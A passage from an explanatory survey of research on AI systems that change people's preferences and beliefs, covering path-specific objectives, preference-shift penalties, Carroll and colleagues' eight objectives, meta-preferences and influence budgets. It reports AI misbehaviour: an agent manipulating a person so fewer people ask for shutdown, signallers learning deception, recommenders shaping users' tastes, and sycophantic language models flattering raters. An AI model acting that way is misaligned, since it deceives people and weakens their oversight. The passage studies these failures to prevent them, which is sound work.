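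where R^N is the reward for its normal task, R^S penalises it for staying on, and "do" means that the calculation sets the instruction to that value regardless of what the agent has done. The agent gains nothing by influencing the instruction. Since the formula includes both instructions, the agent also has a reason to prepare for either one, for instance by not creating other programs that would keep running after a shutdown.

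The same paper constructs a case in which this agent manipulates the person anyway. The manipulation earns a small reward for reasons unrelated to the instruction, and it also stops some people who want a shutdown from asking for one. The person's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had shut down. The objective also gives the agent no reason to tell people what they need to know to give the right instruction.

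### When the useful effects are the delicate ones

A path-specific objective leaves out good influence along with bad. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows both cases with two small games.

In the first game, a signaller is strong with 90 percent probability and weak otherwise. It chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 points if the opponent does not attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

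The opponent attacks whenever it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 points by defending as if it were strong and 1 point by retreating, so an ordinary agent always defends. The researchers then removed the arrow from the signaller's action to the opponent's decision in the causal diagram. The only reward the signaller could still control was the point for acting according to its type, and it learned to retreat when weak. Signalling honestly lowered its average reward from 2.9 to 2.8 points per game.

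In the second game, the signaller knows a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to an opponent, who then bets on what the true number is. The signaller earns points when the opponent bets correctly, but in 10 percent of games it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. All of its reward depends on what the opponent does, so with the arrow cut, every report scores the same and the agent learned nothing.

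The researchers compared this with "shielding", which checks each new policy and rejects it if it is deceptive. The shielded agent learned to report honestly in both games. However, shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and this version checked every possible situation, which would be impractical in a larger game. Sahbane and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, since the best policy in each game is easy to work out by hand.

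The second game resembles teaching, where all the useful effects pass through the learner's beliefs. A tutoring system trained with its pupils' beliefs as the delicate state would have no incentive to teach them anything. Path-specific objectives suit tasks in which an agent can do most of its work without changing the delicate state, such as recommending films that people already want to see.

### Incentive and intention

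Farquhar and colleagues say that their agent does not intend to influence the delicate state, but their notion of intent requires only an incentive and some influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the agent's reasons for its choice. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good, had it also guaranteed that outcome.

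In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

Leaving aside a refinement for chance events, an agent with policy π intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

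E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}]

and no smaller set would do. On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but the variables in Y keep the values they would have had under π.

An agent can have a control incentive on a variable without intending what happens to it. The recommender that shows political posts has a control incentive on the user's opinion. If an agitated user would click on apolitical posts as often as political ones, apolitical posts would do just as well once agitation was guaranteed, so the agitation is intended. If an agitated user would click on only 4 apolitical posts, the recommender would still prefer political posts, so by this definition the agitation is not intended. Yet the recommender would switch to apolitical posts if nothing could agitate the user. The control incentive is the better warning sign for a designer who wants to prevent the recommender's choice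 of posts from depending on its ability to agitate the user.

Ward and colleagues prove that the same graphical test applies to intention and incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting the path therefore rules out both intention and incentive, if the agent's model of the world matches the cut diagram. A language model that has already learned what persuades people may model the world differently, and changing its training objective would not necessarily erase what it learned.

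Neither concept covers side effects, but the law sometimes treats an almost certain side effect as indirectly intended. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance is guilty of murder even if the deaths were not the aim. By that standard, a recommender that foreseeably radicalised its users would do so intentionally, even if it had no incentive to.

Ward and colleagues also suggest testing for intention from the outside by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

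The test can mislead when the guarantee also gives the agent other information. GPT-4 translated a French text about making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. The added sentence may instead have told GPT-4 what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. If a test told a recommender that its users' tastes could not change, the result might be just as hard to interpret.

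### What designers have to know

Even a perfectly run experiment cannot in general measure the quantity that a path-specific objective maximises, except for effects within a single step. Suppose a recommendation makes someone visit more often, and frequent visits both bring in clicks and change the person's tastes. The objective includes the clicks from the extra visits but treats the person's tastes as if those visits had not happened. No trial can observe this combination, because no real user can both make the extra visits and not make them.

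This problem does not arise in a simulator, where designers can rerun the same episode and overwrite part of it. Outside a simulator, they need further assumptions about how the variables are related, and may get only a rough approximation. A poor estimate of Z does not restore the incentive as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, but it leads the agent to plan for users who do not exist.

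Designers must also draw the causal diagram correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that some causal relationships follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective, which makes those easier to draw. The human part is harder. If designers treat people's tastes as delicate but leave mood in the robust state, the agent still has an incentive to make people anxious whenever anxious people click more.

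Beliefs and preferences are also hard to observe. The method still works in principle when the agent cannot see part of the delicate state, provided the designers can see that part and cut the paths to it. A company that knows its users only through their clicks may not meet this condition.

Someone must also decide which parts of the world are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a complicated ethical decision. A company could use their exception for loyalty to protect its profits, by classifying a compulsive habit as loyalty and so keeping the incentive to create that habit.

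## Which preferences to serve when the system can change them

A recommender with no incentive to change its users still changes them as a side effect, and people also change as they grow older, make friends and learn. Designers therefore have to decide whose judgement the system should serve. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Even complete knowledge of Alice's earlier and present preferences would not settle which the assistant should follow.

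Preventing all influence would not solve the problem, because some people want a system to change them. A pupil expects a tutor to change their beliefs, and someone in therapy may hope to stop wanting alcohol.

### Penalties on induced preference shift

Before releasing a recommender, a company could estimate how it would change users' preferences and train it to avoid changes the company has no reason to trust. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences u_t and an item x_t as vectors, and model the user's engagement with the item as the dot product u_t · x_t.

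A company sees only the items it offered and the ones users picked, so it has to infer users' preferences. The researchers assumed a rule for how preferences lead to choices, in which the probability of picking an item grows exponentially with the engagement it offers. They then trained a neural network to predict a user's preferences at the next step from their history. The training favored predictions that made users' actual choices likely under the assumed rule.

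The trained network can simulate a user's interactions with a recommender that no one has used. It predicts the user's preferences, samples a choice from the items the new recommender would offer, adds that choice to the user's history, and repeats.

To judge the predicted changes, the researchers list two "safe" courses that preferences might take. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start (u_0). In the other, they develop as they would if the user received random recommendations (u_t^rnd), which the researchers call natural preference shifts. Random recommendations stand in for an ideal that nobody can observe, a user who can see everything available and choose freely. The recommender then maximises the sum over time of

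u_t · x_t + u_0 · x_t + u_t^rnd · x_t.

An item that appeals only to the user the recommender has created does well on the first term and badly on the other two.

In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. They gradually adopt preferences that they expect to be easier to satisfy, given what the recommender has been offering. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The researchers collected 10,000 histories of 10 steps each and trained the network on 7,500 of them.

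The table gives average totals for recommenders trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users change.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

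Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gathered users in one small region of the circle and showed them items that their earlier selves would have considered slightly worse than nothing. The penalty largely prevented this. It also worked when the researchers trained the recommender only on users simulated by the network. Measured by the users' true preferences, the sum was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network overestimated the sum for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, so that recommender would have looked less harmful than it was, though still worse than the penalised one.

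The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise this sum, so their higher scores are unsurprising and do not show that the sum measures what is good for users. The long-horizon recommender also lost about 30 percent of its engagement, a loss the paper describes as slight but a company might not. The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation is rewarded, and acknowledge that real people change in more complicated ways. The penalty also discourages good changes that are missing from the list of safe ones, such as a lasting love of opera that random recommendations would never have inspired.

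### Eight answers to the question

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for a dynamic-reward MDP, in which the system can influence the person's reward function. They assume the designers already know every reward function the person could have and how each action would change which one the person has, so any remaining difficulty is about values rather than missing information.

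In the table, r_t(θ) is the score the person in cognitive state θ would give step t. The first state is θ_0, the state at step t is θ_t and the final state is θ_H. P_noop is the probability of a state if the system does nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Closest existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_t) | Recommenders trained on clicks over a long horizon |
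| Final reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_H) | Language models trained on people's judgements of finished answers |
| Initial reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_0) | Current-reward optimisation |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ_t = θ) r_t(θ) | The 2022 penalty; path-specific objectives |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_t), using only policies under which the person develops as they would under inaction | None |
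| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t) at each step, ignoring later steps | Recommenders trained on immediate clicks |
| Privileged reward | Σ_t r_t(θ*), for one state θ* that the designers choose | Attempts to correct for people's biases |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; a policy that no version of the person considers worse than inaction | None |

Final reward gives no weight to what people thought before the system influenced them, though it may seem attractive because people often judge better in hindsight. This problem can arise even in a single step. Bob, for example, dislikes conspiracy theories until the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The final Bob scores that step at 100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and at 10 if it does nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophantic language models can be understood in the same way, since flattery influences the person who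 is about to give the rating.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward avoids this by ignoring every later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues test it with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He never starts on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it did, he would hate being a poet.

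In the paper, the unhappy poet scores his life at −10 per step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ambitious Derek would score each step as a poet at 10, and that both score any other step at 0. If the assistant encourages him at each of 10 steps, he is a poet for the last nine.

| What the assistant does | Score by the ambitious Derek | Score by the unhappy poet | Score as Derek lives it |
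|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages him throughout | 90 | −90 | −90 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences makes him a poet, which causes him to dislike poetry. It keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs, because it gives no weight to his present misery. The change in his preferences is a side effect of making him a poet, so removing the assistant's incentive to control his preferences does not prevent it.

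Natural-shift reward gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. Under final reward, the best plan is for the assistant to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop, so that he recovers his ambition in time to look back with approval on the years he hated.

Initial reward can also cause reward lock-in, where a system keeps a person's preferences as they were when it learned their reward function. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest by chance, it would draw him back. Relearning his reward function every month might not help, because if he were still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

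In a variant of the cooking game Overcooked, lock-in can obstruct someone who is merely trying something new. A person and a robot make soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Someone who starts out caring only about serving soup might put an onion in the pot because it is on their way. They would then like both jobs equally and want to divide the work differently. A robot that serves their initial preferences therefore has a reason to block them from the onions, even when adding one would improve the team's score. A robot that maximises real-time reward instead has a reason to block the plates until the person learns to like adding onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate.

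The next table gives the paper's results for Bob, Derek and a feed that can show either ordinary news or clickbait. When several policies are tied under an objective, the paper lists the one that seems least desirable.

| Objective | Bob, not yet a conspiracy theorist | Derek | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Influences him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
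| Final reward | Influences him | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift reward | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the Bob chosen | Depends on the Derek chosen | Depends on the user chosen |
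| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD look best here, but in all three cases both lead to what the paper counts as inaction. They would also stop the AI personal trainer from nudging a tired user to exercise. That case has the same reward values as Bob's, so no formula based on the rewards alone can allow the nudge but rule out the conspiracy theories.

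### Influence that every version of a person accepts

ParetoUD allows influence if every version of the person would accept the result. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π according to the person in state θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every state θ that the person could reach,

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. ParetoUD then picks a policy from this set that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other policy in the set is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

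Inaction always meets the condition, and it is the only option that does when versions of a person disagree strongly enough. Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at k of H steps. His natural self scores this at 10(H − k) − 100k, which is 110k less than the 10H points for doing nothing, so only k = 0 meets the condition. Derek's case works the same way, because the unhappy poet loses 10 points for every step spent writing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action is unambiguously good, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

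The condition can also permit influence that many people would object to. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because every version of Charlie would rather he drank more. But the score Charlie gives his own life falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries constantly and still misses his target. Each version of Charlie judges only how much water he drinks, so none of them takes into account his change from calm to anxious.

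Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Designers must accept one of these risks or make contestable judgements about which influence is legitimate. The examples are simple and were chosen to expose failures, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone whose preferences change.

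### What people want their preferences to be

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that designers need to know what people think of their own preferences. These opinions are meta-preferences, or preferences about other preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Ashton and Franklin also give an example of their own: one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out.

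If a man wants to like mushrooms, a recommender that gradually taught him to like them would be changing him in a way he wants. The 2022 penalty could discourage this change, and a path-specific objective that treats tastes as the delicate state would not reward the system for it. Ashton and Franklin therefore consider both methods unsatisfactory. They also doubt that random recommendations reliably show how a person would naturally change.

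Meta-preferences could distinguish the two cases even though the rewards cannot. The tired user may wish they were keener on exercise, while Bob presumably does not wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could find out by warning users how an item might change them, much as film ratings warn of violence, and asking for their consent. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether this reflects a real preference.

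Asking for consent does not rule out manipulation. Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could deliberately change people's meta-preferences so that they approve of everything else it does, and they leave open how hard this would be. They note that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. But this stability against passing influences does not protect meta-preferences from deliberate manipulation.

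The way a system asks can also influence the answer. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. If a recommender gets more clicks when users consent, it has an incentive to find wording that makes them more likely to consent.

Designers could record people's meta-preferences before the system has any influence on them, or treat those preferences as a delicate state. Recording them early would make consent harder to manufacture, but it repeats the problem of reward lock-in at the level of meta-preferences, since a person may have good reasons to revise what they want to want. Treating them as a delicate state removes the incentive to change them, but the system could still change them as a side effect. Asking people whether they approve of their meta-preferences raises the same question about their answer.

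### Endorsement on reflection

The philosophical case for giving these higher-order judgements authority comes largely from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses this distinction to explain authenticity. On this account, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, but on reflection wants to be a painter, is not fully herself while she practises law. It gives second-order desires particular weight because people shape who they are by deciding which of their desires to identify with.

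Recommenders cannot infer these desires from behaviour. Brown points out that a user who stops at a video for 12 seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, thought it a waste of time or been talking to their spouse. Brown also cites an experiment in which people could set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 16 percent. A recommender would have inferred from their earlier phone use that they wanted more screen time.

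Derek's case shows that reflective endorsement does not settle whether an assistant should serve a person's earlier or later preferences. He may sincerely endorse his ambition before he becomes a poet and just as sincerely reject it afterwards. The assistant would still have to choose between these two second-order judgements.

Brown also thinks that people form second-order desires partly through outside influences, such as advice from friends and relatives, and now algorithms. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify began recommending lesbian and bisexual stories and music. Brown counts this as a gain in self-understanding, so a recommender's role in prompting a desire cannot by itself discredit it.

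Brown's remedy is to explain recommendations to users. In Brown's example, an imagined user called Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim, but her feed is full of conservative religious content. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her family. The recommender actually showed her this content because of the neighbourhood she lives in, and an accurate explanation might have prevented her mistake.

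This suggests testing an influenced desire by whether the person would keep it after an accurate account of where it came from. The test would rule out desires that rest on an error, like Farah's. But if Bob knew exactly how the system had changed him and was grateful, his desire would pass, because the influence would also have changed how he judges the explanation. Brown adds that the most complex recommenders are still hard to explain in terms users can understand.

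Brown also wants users to have more control, for example by telling a conversational recommender what they would like to see. But many users ignore the controls they already have, and complete control could prevent discoveries like House's, since she was unlikely to ask for music she did not yet know would interest her.

### Limits on the size and speed of influence

Limits on influence do not depend on the user's approval. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose them as one of five constraints on a system that otherwise tries to improve a person's well-being. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

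Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance. The system must keep the sum of Δ(t) over all steps below a budget B, and each single Δ(t) below a cap δ_max. With a budget of 10, for instance, the system could hold a person 0.1 units from the baseline for 100 steps, or 2 units away for five steps if the cap allowed it.

The formulas need two corrections. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the baseline, so a system could move them the whole permitted distance in one step. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages. A recommender that pushed a user to the left or to the right with equal probability could leave the average unchanged, which the formula would count as no change, even though the user would become more extreme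 either way.

This approach handles influence on higher-order judgements better than asking for consent does. Kanwal and Tran include short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values in θ, so changing what a person wants to want would also use up the budget. But the system must infer all of these from behaviour and feedback that it can influence, and a person's values are harder to infer from clicks than their tastes are.

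Another of the five constraints requires the person to endorse the outcome by the preferences they have at the end. Alone, this has the same weakness as final reward, since a converted Bob would endorse his conversion. It is more demanding when combined with the budget, which keeps Bob's final preferences close to those he would have had anyway.

A third constraint forbids the system to increase the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out showing Bob conspiracy theories that mislead him, even if he came to like them, but would allow an honest personal trainer. The system could not satisfy the constraint by influencing Bob's values, provided that someone else decides what counts as an error. The constraint does not cover changes of taste that involve no false belief, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited.

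Kanwal and Tran propose a framework but report no experiments, and they leave designers to choose the budget, the distance measure and the baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system. For many other systems, the obvious baseline is no intervention, which they admit is inadequate when a person's preferences are already harmful. If a gambler's addiction would have continued without intervention, a system that helped them stop would use up its budget, while one that kept showing them casinos might use none.
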